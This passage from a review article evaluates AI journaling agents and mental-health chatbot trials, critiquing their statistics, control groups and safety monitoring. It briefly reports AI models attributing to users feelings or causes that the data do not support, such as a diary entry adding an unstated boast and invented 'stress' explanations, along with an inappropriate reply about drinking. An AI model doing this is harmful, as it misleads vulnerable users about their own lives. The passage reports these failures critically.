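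Psychiatrists also received an alert whenever a conversation entered the stage for suicide and self-harm, and they could follow it live and step in. About 6% of all messages came from this stage. The team monitored every conversation live during each patient's first week and reviewed later conversations within 12 hours. When a 19-year-old repeatedly mentioned suicide and self-harm, the team paused her use for three days, and she resumed after an assessment at the clinic. Because the study tested the app with psychiatrists on call, it is weak evidence about how the app would work without them.

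Thirty-six patients started the four-week study and 28 finished. Kim and colleagues excluded people with specific suicidal intentions or a history of psychosis. The patients who finished were 12 to 28 years old, with an average age of 17.6, and half had severe symptoms. They wrote 501 entries, about 18 each, in sessions that averaged seven minutes.

MindfulDiary doesn't contact users first, but the researchers sent a reminder to anyone who had missed three days in a row and removed patients who didn't respond. The figure of 18 entries therefore leaves out the eight patients who dropped out because they lacked time or had become less interested. Loss of interest is also a symptom of depression.

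Kim and colleagues measured depression, anxiety and coping three times but left the results out of the paper as outside its scope. They also had no comparison group. The study shows that many young patients will keep such a journal for a month if someone reminds them, but not whether they got better.

### What the psychiatrists saw

Five psychiatrists used a dashboard that showed each patient's questionnaire scores, entries and full conversations, along with GPT-4's summaries of events and emotions. They spent five to ten minutes on each patient, usually checking the scores, reading the summaries, and opening the conversations only when something had risen or fallen sharply. So they could easily miss a mistake in a stable patient's summary.

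The psychiatrists still found the entries useful. One was glad to read about good days, which patients rarely mention at the clinic. Another thought that a program could ask whether a patient's mother had once treated them well, but that a psychiatrist who asked might seem to be taking the mother's side.

The dashboard also let psychiatrists read the diary. One patient asked his psychiatrist, "Have you seen what I wrote?" Another psychiatrist worried that some patients would exaggerate their distress to influence the people around them. Another risk is that a patient writes about a crisis and assumes that someone will read it that night. The study team would have seen such an entry within 12 hours, but in ordinary care a psychiatrist might not open it until the next monthly appointment.

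### Questions that deepen a bad mood

All these agents may encourage rumination, which means going over bad feelings and their causes again and again. A published conversation shows how this could happen. A 19-year-old patient wrote that she felt pathetic, and the agent asked whether this happened often, why it was getting worse, what was causing her stress, which problem was most pressing, and what worried her most about it. By the end she was writing that people disliked her, talked behind her back and left her out.

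Her psychiatrist would probably want to know this, and writing it down may have been a relief. But five questions in a row took her further into the problem, and none was about a friend she trusted or what she might do next.

Other patients had the opposite experience. One said that when he wrote alone, he could often think only of the emotion he was noting down, and that the agent's questions about other topics got him thinking more broadly. Another patient said she disliked studying but was proud when her game character grew stronger. The agent asked whether she could bring that feeling to her studies, and she said she already felt the same pride when she met her daily study goals. Questions about why someone feels bad may tend to feed rumination, while questions that broaden the subject may interrupt it. Kim and colleagues didn't measure rumination, so testing this would take an experiment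 that randomly assigns people to one kind of question or the other.

Summaries carry a similar risk for people with delusions. One of the psychiatrists worried that such patients would reread their entries and see their delusions confirmed, especially if the model's summary emphasised the distorted parts. The study couldn't test this because it excluded people with a history of psychosis. A commercial app that doesn't ask about psychosis couldn't exclude them.

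### Whose diary is it?

A 17-year-old told MindfulDiary that he had felt "like I did something great" when his father praised a cake he had made. The app then wrote a first-person diary entry for him, which added that he felt "like I am an amazing person" and that this "might be a wrong thought". The published excerpt leaves out some of the conversation, so he may have said these things himself. If he didn't, the model made up both the boast and the doubt about it.

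He liked the feature because he used to get stuck on what to write next, and now he could "just tell the story of my day" and get back a well-structured entry. Without it, someone whose depression makes writing hard may not keep a diary at all. He could also edit the text, although someone without the energy to write may not have enough to correct an entry either.

Other tools do more of the writing. DiaryMate suggests the next sentence of an entry based on the previous one. Cox and colleagues write that findings on DiaryMate indicate users may rely too heavily on the model's emotional expressions. For example, a person who is unsure whether they feel angry or hurt might accept "hurt" because DiaryMate suggested it.

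AutoJournaling, the system that works from phone screenshots, does all of the writing. In *AutoJournaling*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024) had the model list the day's events, guess the user's feelings and give a reason for each guess. They deleted everything from the three students' own diaries that a phone couldn't have captured, then compared what remained with the model's output. The similarity scores were about 0.9 out of 1, but it's hard to know whether that is good without a comparison, such as the score for a diary from the wrong day. The deleted parts included experiences such as in-person meetings, which may be the ones people most want to remember.

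The research on expressive writing doesn't support having an agent do this much of the writing, because the participants in those trials wrote their own entries.

### MindScape: from phone data to a question

*MindScape Study* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) based its questions on how people had been behaving. Its Android app records movement, sleep, location, calls, text messages, app use and the length of conversations near the phone. The app uses a campus map to detect whether a student was in a library, gym, cafeteria or fraternity house.

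On weekdays, the program compares the day's figures with the student's average over the past 30 days. It sends GPT-4 this comparison, the student's ranking of four topics (social interaction, sleep, fitness and digital habits), the week of the academic term and the previous two prompts to avoid repetition. The student also reports how the day went, and if their mood is low, the program instructs GPT-4 to write a prompt about gratitude or self-compassion. This is one way to avoid encouraging rumination, though someone who has just had terrible news may not want to list what they are grateful for.

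Suppose a student who ranked social interaction first usually has an hour of conversation a day but had only 20 minutes today. GPT-4 might then write a prompt like one from the study, which began "Your social interactions have lessened recently" and asked the student to think of someone to get back in touch with.

GPT-4 didn't use earlier journal entries to write these prompts. If the student had written on Monday that she was staying in because her grandmother had died, GPT-4 could still write a prompt on Tuesday pointing out that she was seeing fewer people. MindfulDiary, by contrast, works from what patients write, so it can't detect when they leave something out.

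MindScape contacts students first, but always on a schedule. Phone data affect what its messages are about but not whether it sends them. A notification invites the student to journal two hours before their usual bedtime. The app also sends four short messages, which Nepal and colleagues call check-ins, at 12:30, 3:30, 6:30 and 11 pm. These mostly comment on the last few hours, for example "Caught up with some calls and social apps this morning", and the student answers with a thumbs up or down.

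Fourteen of the 20 students rated the evening prompts moderately or very relevant, compared with 11 for the check-ins. The 11 pm check-in drew the fewest responses but had the highest ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down, at 4.8 to 1. The ratio may be high because students who disliked getting a message at that hour didn't answer it.

### The eight-week study

Nepal and colleagues recruited 12 graduate students and eight undergraduates at Dartmouth College. Eleven of the 20 already kept a journal. The researchers excluded applicants with high depression scores because nobody would be monitoring the prompts. The students used the tailored prompts for six weeks and then got the same open question every day for two weeks.

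These are some of the changes between the start of the study and the end of the sixth week:

| Measure | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | +7.2% | 0.05 |
| Negative mood | −10.6% | 0.05 |
| Loneliness | −6.5% | 0.07 |
| Mindfulness | +6.8% | 0.02 |
| Self-reflection | +5.8% | 0.04 |
| Positive relations with others | −12.9% | 0.04 |

Stress fell by 11% and anxiety by 8%, but neither change was statistically significant. Nepal and colleagues counted p-values up to 0.10 as significant. They tested at least 23 measures, so two or three would pass that threshold by chance even if nothing had changed. Eight passed, more than chance alone would usually produce, but one of them was the fall in positive relations.

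The larger problem is the lack of a control group. The students may have felt better because of the journaling, the one-minute breathing exercise before each entry, the attention, or the time of term. Nepal and colleagues say clearly that the study was exploratory, not a controlled trial. Later researchers are less careful. Cox and colleagues, for example, write that the system "was shown to improve multiple well-being indicators".

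The last two weeks can't serve as a comparison either, because too few students answered the weekly mood survey. About 15 answered in a typical week before then, but only six did in week seven and three in week eight.

In a rough comparison, entries averaged about 44 words with both kinds of prompt. Students used more pronouns and wrote more about other people with the tailored prompts, but used more emotional language with the open question (8.2% of words against 5.8%). The open question always came last, so the difference may be due to the time of term. It's also plausible that students asked about screen time write only about that, and may not mention that they're miserable.

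### Did behaviour change after an entry?

Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal (August 2026) went back to the MindScape data in *Not All Nudges Land* to see whether students changed what they did after writing. They matched each of 369 entries from the first six weeks to a behaviour, such as walking or phone calls, and compared the average for that behaviour in the three days before the entry with the average in the three days after.

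Students' behaviour moved in the desired direction over the three days after an entry in 45.8% of cases. If journaling had no effect, day-to-day variation alone would produce a figure of about half, or slightly less because ties count as no improvement. The overall result therefore provides no evidence that an entry changed students' behaviour.

Mehjabin and colleagues emphasise that improvement varied by behaviour. Walking improved in 58% of cases and incoming text messages in 63%, but the behaviours that most depended on other people, such as visits to fraternity houses and conversations in places where students ate, improved in only 15 to 22%. The researchers conclude that prompts are unlikely to change behaviour that needs other people's cooperation.

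This is plausible, since a student can decide to go for a walk but can't control whether friends are free for lunch. However, incoming texts, which depend entirely on other people, had the highest rate. Conversations at home, which also need another person, improved in 48% of cases, while cycling and gym time, which people can do alone, improved in 12.5% and 20%.

Ties may explain the pattern better, because a student who visited no fraternity house in the three days before an entry or the three days after it counts as not having improved. Rare activities will therefore tend to get low scores whatever effect the journal has, and cycling and gym visits are probably rare too. The high scores aren't strong evidence either. The 63% for incoming texts is 22 of 35 entries, which could easily happen by chance.

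The analysis also tested whether features of the writing predicted improvement. A language model labelled each entry by whether the student stated an intention to change. Neither this nor any other single feature of the text predicted improvement overall, though some patterns appeared in smaller groups. For instance, incoming texts rose after all eight entries that stated an intention and were matched to that behaviour, compared with about half of the entries that stated none. With 26 behaviours examined, one or two such patterns are likely to appear by chance.

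The labels are also unreliable. When the researchers labelled 30 entries themselves, they agreed with the model about 70% of the time. The model put about 73% of all the entries in one category, "non-intention", so someone who gave every entry that label without reading it would have matched the model slightly more often. One published example of an "intention" is a student's comment that texting "is exhausting and removes me from the present moment", which hardly describes a plan.

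Mehjabin and colleagues suggest that when a user states an intention in fewer than about 25 words, an agent could write to them the next day to ask whether they had acted on it. The message would draw on the user's own words, as did the proactive messages that participants in the ComPeer study seemed to like best. But the data can't show that this would work, and a student who wrote "should call mum" in a private journal might not expect the agent to bring it up.

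### Prompts that change what people believe about themselves

An agent that comments on someone's data can influence how they see themselves. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, tested how often language models explain more than the data support. They had three models explain why a student's activity, sleep or mood on a given day differed from that student's recent pattern. Across 14,922 explanations, the models often described the change correctly but added a cause the data didn't support, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

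Giving the models more data didn't reliably help. Instructions to stay within the evidence and admit gaps reduced the problem but didn't remove it. All three models were small, so the strongest current ones may do better. But even a perfect model can't tell from step counts alone whether someone stayed in because they were sad or because it was raining. The user often can't check the explanation either, because most people don't know for certain why they slept badly on a given night, and "stress" is nearly always believable.

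A prompt phrased as a question avoids stating a cause, but it can still make assumptions. One MindScape prompt asked how a quick outdoor walk might "boost your day and connections", which assumes that a walk would help and that the student's connections need a boost. Social interaction was the subject of 42% of the tailored prompts, and students' ratings of their relationships fell during those six weeks. Repeated comments about seeing fewer people might have contributed to that decline, but the study can't show whether they did, and loneliness fell over the same period.

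A good reply to this worry is that people miss things about their own lives. One MindScape user said the prompts made them realise they hadn't been socialising in person as much, and they started contacting friends they rarely saw. An agent could keep this benefit by stating what it recorded and letting the student interpret it, as in "Your phone picked up fewer conversations this week than usual. Does that match how the week felt?" The student can then correct a misleading record, for example by explaining that the phone was in a bag.

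*Designing KRIYA* (Zhu, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype app that discusses sleep and step data with the user. In the morning, the user picks a realistic range for the day, called a "comfort zone", instead of a single target. In the evening, a "detective mode" compares the day with that range and offers possible reasons for any surprise.

Eighteen students tried the app in hour-long interviews. They found reflection supportive or pressuring depending on the app's emotional framing. But the data were made up, and a comment that easily prompts curiosity about an imaginary person's bad night might hurt someone who has slept three hours and blames themselves.

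### Questions chosen by a clinician

PATRIKA, a voice journal for people with Parkinson's disease, restricts the language model much more. In *AI-Enabled Conversational Journaling for Advancing Parkinson's Disease Symptom Tracking*, Rashik, Kochar and colleagues (2025) had a neurologist choose six common symptoms and ten topics to ask about. If a patient mentions a tremor, the program can ask how long it lasted or when they last took their medication. If they mention a fall, it can ask where it happened. A trained classifier picks the question, and GPT-3 only rewords it to fit the patient's history. The program discards the new wording if it strays too far from the original.

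This makes it hard for the agent to suggest that a tremor was due to stress. It also makes the agent rigid. In a two-week home study, which eight people completed, the agent missed or misread what the patient meant in 24 of 92 cases, although it had scored 98% on the team's own test sentences. The team had expected patients to report one symptom at a time, but five of the eight described exercise, medication and symptoms at once. When one patient mentioned fatigue, which wasn't on the list, the agent asked about their tremor. About 16% of its follow-up questions were irrelevant. Rashik and colleagues later raised its accuracy at identifying what patients meant to 99%.

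PATRIKA waits for the patient to speak first, but the lead researcher emailed each participant every two days to check for technical problems. As with MindfulDiary, regular contact from a person may explain some of the steady use. Studies of agents that wait for users to start can therefore include a lot of unrequested contact from people.

### The privacy cost of sensing

Phone data can help someone who is too tired to type, but the apps collect a lot of it. MindScape uses the microphone to detect conversations, and one participant mentioned "that little green light" that appeared on the phone whenever the microphone was on. People talking to the participant may not have known what the light meant. AutoJournaling captured chats on the screen, and its prompt included an instruction to log anyone else involved in an event, even though those people hadn't joined the study.

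Nepal and colleagues removed identifying details before sending data to OpenAI, sent only high-level figures, and let students turn off any kind of sensing. These steps are reasonable, but a record of when someone sleeps, parties and stops calling people is sensitive even without a name, and the more detailed data went to the project's own server.

Leaving out the sensors doesn't solve the problem, because a diary can also reveal a lot. In an earlier study, a research team found that models could score all five major personality traits from about two weeks of one-minute diaries. The team's newer paper, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, tested whether the same diaries also reveal signs of mental illness.

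*Journaling with large language models* proposes a stronger protection: keeping everything on the user's own device, including the model, so that the company never needs to see the entries. But a phone can only run a fairly small model, and Zhu and colleagues found that unsupported explanations varied a lot between models. A designer would have to check that the phone's model doesn't give unsupported reasons for a bad night.

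Another risk of an agent writing first is that other people may see its message on a locked screen. An observation like "You've been seeing fewer people lately" is private inside a journal but would be embarrassing if someone else read it on a phone lying on a table. MindScape's evening notification mostly avoids this because the personal question appears only after the student taps the notification, says how the day was and finishes the breathing exercise.

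## Randomised trials of AI well-being agents

Most field studies of journaling agents had a few dozen participants at most and no comparison group. Larger randomised trials can show whether an agent improves how people feel, and in two of them participants also got notifications or daily prompts. But none of the researchers in these trials randomly assigned people to either an agent that wrote first or the same agent without that feature, although the ComPeer team did so with 24 students.

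### Flourish: an app for students

Flourish is a phone app built around a chatbot called Sunnie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini during its trial. A session starts with a question about how the student feels, continues as a conversation and leads to an activity, such as journaling, listing three good things or paying someone a compliment. The app awards badges, counts streaks and produces a weekly report. Students who opt in also get notifications with reminders, affirmations and check-ins, some prewritten and some generated by a model.

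In a six-week trial in autumn 2024, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges to get the app or join a waitlist. The researchers asked students with the app to try to use it at least two days a week. "Proactive" in the paper's title, *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, means preventive.

| Measure (range) | App group, start → week 6 | Waitlist group, start → week 6 | p-value |
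|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (0–36) | 18.9 → 19.4 | 18.5 → 17.2 | 0.020 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.58 → 5.10 | 5.60 → 5.40 | 0.040 |
| Belonging (0–10) | 5.64 → 6.11 | 5.61 → 5.68 | 0.032 |
| Resilience (6–30) | 18.7 → 19.3 | 19.0 → 18.7 | 0.036 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | 15.2 → 15.0 | 15.4 → 13.7 | 0.037 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | 44.6 → 44.9 | 45.0 → 44.3 | 0.030 |
| Negative mood (0–36) | 12.8 → 12.3 | 13.4 → 12.9 | 0.93 |

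At week six, positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher in the app group than in the waitlist group. The app group had also started slightly higher, and the difference in change between the groups was closer to 0.25 standard deviations. About three-quarters of that difference came from the waitlist group getting worse. Cachia and colleagues call this buffering, meaning that the app protected students from the usual decline over a term.

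The app's effects on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing were about 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations, similar to or a little larger than the average benefit of expressive writing. It had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic work. Cachia and colleagues think this is because the students were mostly well to begin with and used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week.

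The six significant results have uncorrected p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. The team tested 12 outcomes, not counting subscales, and the strictest common correction for 12 tests would require a p-value below about 0.004. All six are well above that. The paper's text and table give slightly different p-values (0.047 and 0.036 for resilience, for example), probably because they come from different versions of the analysis.

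The app may still have had an effect. If it had none, chance would produce less than one significant result in 12 on average. But the outcomes overlap, because a student who feels cheerful while filling in the survey will probably also report feeling less lonely and more resilient, so the six results are much weaker evidence than six independent findings would be.

The usage figures are inconsistent. Cachia and colleagues report that students used the app on an average of 3.49 days a week, but their totals for the three two-week periods (5.85, 4.58 and 5.46 days) add up to about 16 days in six weeks, or roughly 2.6 days a week. The reported standard deviation of 3.46 days is also strange. It is almost the largest possible for a number between 0 and 7, and would mean that nearly every student used the app either every day or never. Students copied these numbers from a log in the app, and some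 may have entered a total for more than one week. The lower average is more believable, since only 43% of students met the two-day minimum in all three periods.

Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish Science, which makes the app, and sit on its board. Another author, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code. Outsiders can therefore check the analysis, but reanalysis can't correct the choice of comparison group, which favoured the product.

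### Therabot: daily prompts for people with symptoms

The Therabot trial addresses more directly whether contact helps people who are struggling, because its participants had symptoms. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested a chatbot they had developed from expert-written therapy dialogues. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waitlist.

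For four weeks, participants given Therabot received a daily prompt to use it. They then kept the app for another four weeks without prompts. Those who used it sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), depression scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points in the waitlist group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

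The Therabot group's advantage over the waitlist was still significant at eight weeks, a month after the daily prompts had stopped, so people apparently didn't need the prompts to keep benefiting. They may still have needed them at the start. Everyone in the group got prompts in the first month and nobody did in the second, so the trial can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the chatbot.

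The trial excluded some of the people at greatest risk, including those in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*. A 2026 review, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, notes that the eating-disorder group was at raised risk but did not yet have an established disorder. The reduction in their concerns about weight is therefore evidence about prevention.

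Heinz and colleagues measured harm by counting how often staff had to intervene. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The waitlist group had no conversations to check and so no comparable count, which means these figures don't show whether Therabot made crises more or less common.

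In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in about once for every four users, assuming half of the 210 participants had the chatbot. At that rate, a product with a million users would need more than 250,000 interventions over a similar period. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the researcher Nicholas Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. That shortage is the main argument for therapy chatbots, but it also makes it hard to find staff to supervise them.

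### What a waitlist can't rule out

A waitlist is much better than no comparison group. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, and found that their depression fell by 0.80 standard deviations. Some of the researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The study had no control group and included only people who completed at least one follow-up survey. Some of these users would probably have improved without Ash, as the Therabot waitlist group did before using the app.

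A waitlist doesn't control for expectations, because people on it know they are waiting. The Flourish team introduced its app as "a free, science-based well-being app", and students then rated their own moods. Those with the app had a reason to expect improvement and perhaps to report it. Students on the waitlist had no such reason, and some may have been disappointed. Any pleasant daily activity, such as writing in a notebook, might therefore have led to better ratings than the waitlist. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of general engagement.

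A waitlist trial also tests everything in the app at once, so it can't show which part helped. When the Flourish team asked students what using the app was like, 22% credited the chatbot with some benefit, 8% the activities and 1% the weekly report. These comments show some of what students noticed, but people are poor judges of which part of a program changed their mood. Comparing students who turned notifications on with those who left them off wouldn't show whether notifications helped either, since keener students are more likely to turn them on.

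Flourish Science is now sponsoring a larger trial, the *Study of Student Flourishing*. It started in September 2025 with a planned enrolment of 2,500 students at 11 institutions, and its registry entry lists it as recruiting. The trial will compare a waitlist, the app alone, and the app with a friend who acts as a "Flourish Buddy". Comparing the two app groups will show what a human partner adds. The comparison with the waitlist will be more precise than before but have the same weaknesses.

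This trial could also test notifications without recruiting more students. If its groups are equal in size, about 1,670 students will get the app. Turning on notifications for a random half would create two groups of about 830 before dropouts, roughly enough to detect a benefit as small as that of expressive writing. The registry entry doesn't mention this comparison.

### Trials that gave everyone something to do

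In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Word games are a tougher comparison than a waitlist because, like chatting, they take time, involve typing and offer something new each day. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

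The two groups did differ in how much they wanted company. On days 7 and 14, Replika users agreed more strongly with statements such as "I want or need company right now", averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game players, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect. That would be welcome if it led people to call a friend, but it could also mean that chatting with Replika left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

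People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it that way reported larger, mostly good effects on their relationships, but they did not score differently on the social health questionnaire. These are correlations within the chatbot group, so they don't show that a humanlike agent improves or damages relationships. They do suggest that the people who most need company are also the most inclined to treat an agent's message as if it came from a person.

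The researchers themselves sent reminders to both groups, every day in the first week and every three or four days after that, and paid bonuses for regular use. People chatted with Replika on 6.6 days a week. The word-game players were just as regular, so this probably reflects the reminders and bonuses more than the appeal of a companion.

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, had 52 students in Singapore spend five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and another five writing a journal, in random order. Students started each session themselves within a set three-hour window and spent at least five minutes on it.

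Dependence on generative AI averaged 2.66 out of 5 after the chatbot week and 2.61 after the journaling week. The confidence interval rules out an average increase of more than about 0.2 points. This is mildly reassuring, but emotional dependence probably takes longer than five days to develop. About half of the students did the chatbot week first, so any lasting increase would also have raised their score after journaling.

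Self-esteem was slightly higher after journaling than after chatting with the AI (2.72 against 2.63 on a four-point scale, p = 0.045). Ho and colleagues conclude that friendly chat with an AI comes with a trade-off for self-esteem, but their evidence is very weak. Self-esteem was the only one of ten exploratory outcomes that differed, and their Bayesian analysis found the data about equally likely with or without a real difference. They also took no measurements at the start, so they can't tell whether journaling raised self-esteem or the chatbot lowered it.

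*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews an experiment on loneliness that De Freitas co-wrote. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief returned each day for a week but didn't build up. In another team's experiment, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion, although people had met the peer briefly in person first.

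These results are compatible with the Replika trial, because an agent may make someone less lonely for an evening but not three weeks later. If so, check-ins would have to be repeated to keep working, and that repetition might lead people to depend on them.

Designers of mental health agents put a lot of effort into prompts and conversation structure, but it isn't clear how much this helps. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared ChatMind, an app that leads people through a structured brief therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT and no intervention. They randomised 147 adults and asked those with a chatbot to hold nine conversations over three weeks.

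Depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no intervention. Both differences are below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest change that matters to patients. There were no significant effects on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. The ChatMind result is also fragile, because its corrected p-value of 0.046 comes from a one-sided test, which the team had registered. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.09.

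ChatMind and ChatGPT didn't differ significantly on any outcome, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate difference in either direction. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of participants completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group, who needed a promo code to start. The researchers emailed participants twice a week, so this trial too included regular contact from people.

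### The average across trials

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants. On average, chatbots reduced problems such as depression and anxiety by 0.30 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.59, so the average effect could be close to zero.

The average effect is a poor predictor of how well any particular agent will work. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. It runs from −0.85, a large harm, to 1.67, far above the 0.11 to 0.61 that Kuta and colleagues cite as typical for psychotherapy for depression. The interval is so wide partly because the trials tested very different things. Some had little in common with a journaling agent, such as a chatbot in an online English-speaking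 course and the use of ChatGPT to help explain knee surgery to patients before they consented to it.

The analysis also excludes comparisons between two chatbots. It leaves out positive outcomes such as happiness, so Flourish's main results wouldn't have qualified. Chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support had larger effects than those for specific tasks. But the trials also differed in their participants and methods, so this doesn't show that making an agent more sociable would make it more effective. Zhang and colleagues tested whether human assistance, social purpose and the type of control group explained the differences between trials. They did not test whether the agent writing first explained them.

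### Who was left out, and how the teams counted harms

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial, mainly about safety, run by Woebot Health, the company behind the earlier rule-based chatbot Woebot. Campellone, Flom and their colleagues all worked for the company. From October 2023, the company randomly assigned 160 adults to two weeks with either the usual rule-based version or one in which a language model generated text. Both versions included an exercise for challenging negative thoughts and a gratitude journal. Users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem in 98% of cases, compared with 69% for the rule-based version.

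The team recorded adverse events throughout the trial and found none that were serious or caused by the app. But only 81 people used the generative version, so the true rate of serious events could still be as high as about 4%. Two staff members also read each of the 2,207 texts the model generated. None of these texts broke the rules against medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answering off-topic questions.

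A reply can follow all of these rules and still be bad. When a user wrote only that they were feeling "hungover", Woebot replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Campellone and colleagues classed this as undesired behaviour but not a failure. The reply would be worse for someone trying to stop drinking.

The researchers excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent to act on them, and anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year. Worryingly, about one in five participants (33 of 159) still wrote at least one message that the company's classifier flagged as potentially concerning. The classifier's training labels defined this as clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a reference to recent action. Some of these messages were probably false alarms, but companies clearly need to keep looking for risk after screening users at sign-up. In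 this trial, the program kept flagged messages away from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines.

The other teams did less to look for harm:

| Trial | Contact that users had not requested | Exclusions for mental health risk | How the team counted harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachia and colleagues: Flourish | None by default; notifications were opt-in | None described | Staff reviewed flagged conversations, but the paper gives no total |
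| Heinz and colleagues: Therabot | Daily prompts for four weeks, Therabot group only | Treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis | Staff interventions and corrected replies |
| Campellone and colleagues: Woebot | None described | Suicidal plan or intent; attempt in the past year | Adverse events, flagged messages and a review of all generated text |
| Guingrich and Graziano: Replika | Researchers' reminders, both groups | None described | Users' ratings of harm or help to their relationships |
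| Ho and colleagues: ChatGPT as a friend | None described | None described | A dependence questionnaire |
| Kuta and colleagues: ChatMind | Researchers' emails, all groups | Current psychiatric treatment | No incidents reported; no method described |

Reviewing conversations can catch a dangerous reply from the agent but is a poor way to detect harm from unrequested contact. Suppose someone too depressed to answer daily prompts feels guilty about ignoring them and deletes the app. The transcript would contain no bad reply, and if they also ignored the final survey, the researchers would count them only as a dropout.

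More than a quarter of the students in the Flourish trial did not complete the week-six survey, and 37% of participants in the ChatMind trial did not complete the final survey. In the ChatMind trial, people whose depression interfered more with their lives at the start were somewhat less likely to complete the final survey (p = 0.05).

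## Experiments on reminders and human outreach to people at risk

Most experiments that isolated the effect of contacting people first used messages that no language model wrote or timed. Some tested app reminders, and others tested letters and texts to people who had been suicidal.

### Randomising every message

In a micro-randomised trial, researchers repeatedly randomise whether to send the same person a message at a given moment, whereas an ordinary trial randomly assigns each person to a group once. One user might get a reminder on Monday, none on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. Researchers then compare what people did after getting a message with what they did when none came. Keen and reluctant users contribute to both sides of the comparison, and researchers can check whether messages work better at certain times.

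Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues (2018), in *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, used this design in JOOL, a commercial well-being app for employees. Some of the team worked for the company behind the app. JOOL asks users to rate their sleep, energy, willpower and other measures each day, and can send health tips based on those ratings, such as a suggestion to meditate when energy is low. The program randomly picked one of six times between 8:30 am and 8:30 pm, then chose at random, with even odds, whether to send a tip. The trial covered 1,255 users over 89 days.

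Users were 3.9% more likely to fill in their ratings within 24 hours if they got a tip (95% interval 1% to 8%). This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 users would have filled them in anyway, a tip would raise that to about 31. The effect was largest at 12:30 pm (8.8%), when many office workers have lunch, but the analysis by time of day was exploratory. Tips also seemed to work better at weekends (8.7%) than on weekdays (2.5%), though that difference wasn't significant.

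The trial provides little evidence about people who had stopped using the app. Of the 3,300 people who had it, 62% didn't have notifications enabled, so the researchers left them out. The program also contacted inactive users less often, in case frequent prompts led them to delete the app. After 30 days without activity, it waited 15 days between decisions about prompting them.

The effect was much larger in a trial of Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, partly because the researchers measured it over a shorter period. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) randomised 349 new users at 8 pm each evening for 30 days to receive a notification or not. People opened the app within the hour on about 13% of evenings with a notification and 4% of evenings without one, a 3.5-fold increase after adjustment.

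Over the next 24 hours, the figures were 35% and 28%. The gap shrank from about nine percentage points to under seven, which suggests that people would have made roughly a quarter of the extra first-hour visits later anyway.

Half of the notifications used the app's standard request to complete a mood and drinks diary. The other half came from a set of 30 new messages, written with feedback from behavioural scientists to make the app seem more useful. The two kinds worked about equally well, so using a language model to improve the wording of every reminder may add little.

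Bell and colleagues also assigned 120 users to get a daily reminder and 97 to get none. Half of the users with daily reminders had stopped using the app by day 11, compared with day 7 for those without. The difference wasn't significant, but the team had planned for 400 people in each group and could easily have missed a real benefit. The team didn't analyse how much people drank because the diary entries were too unreliable.

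In another micro-randomised trial, *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, tailored notifications got people with high blood pressure to use an app more, but didn't make them more active or reduce their salt intake in the short term.

### Receptivity and prompt fatigue

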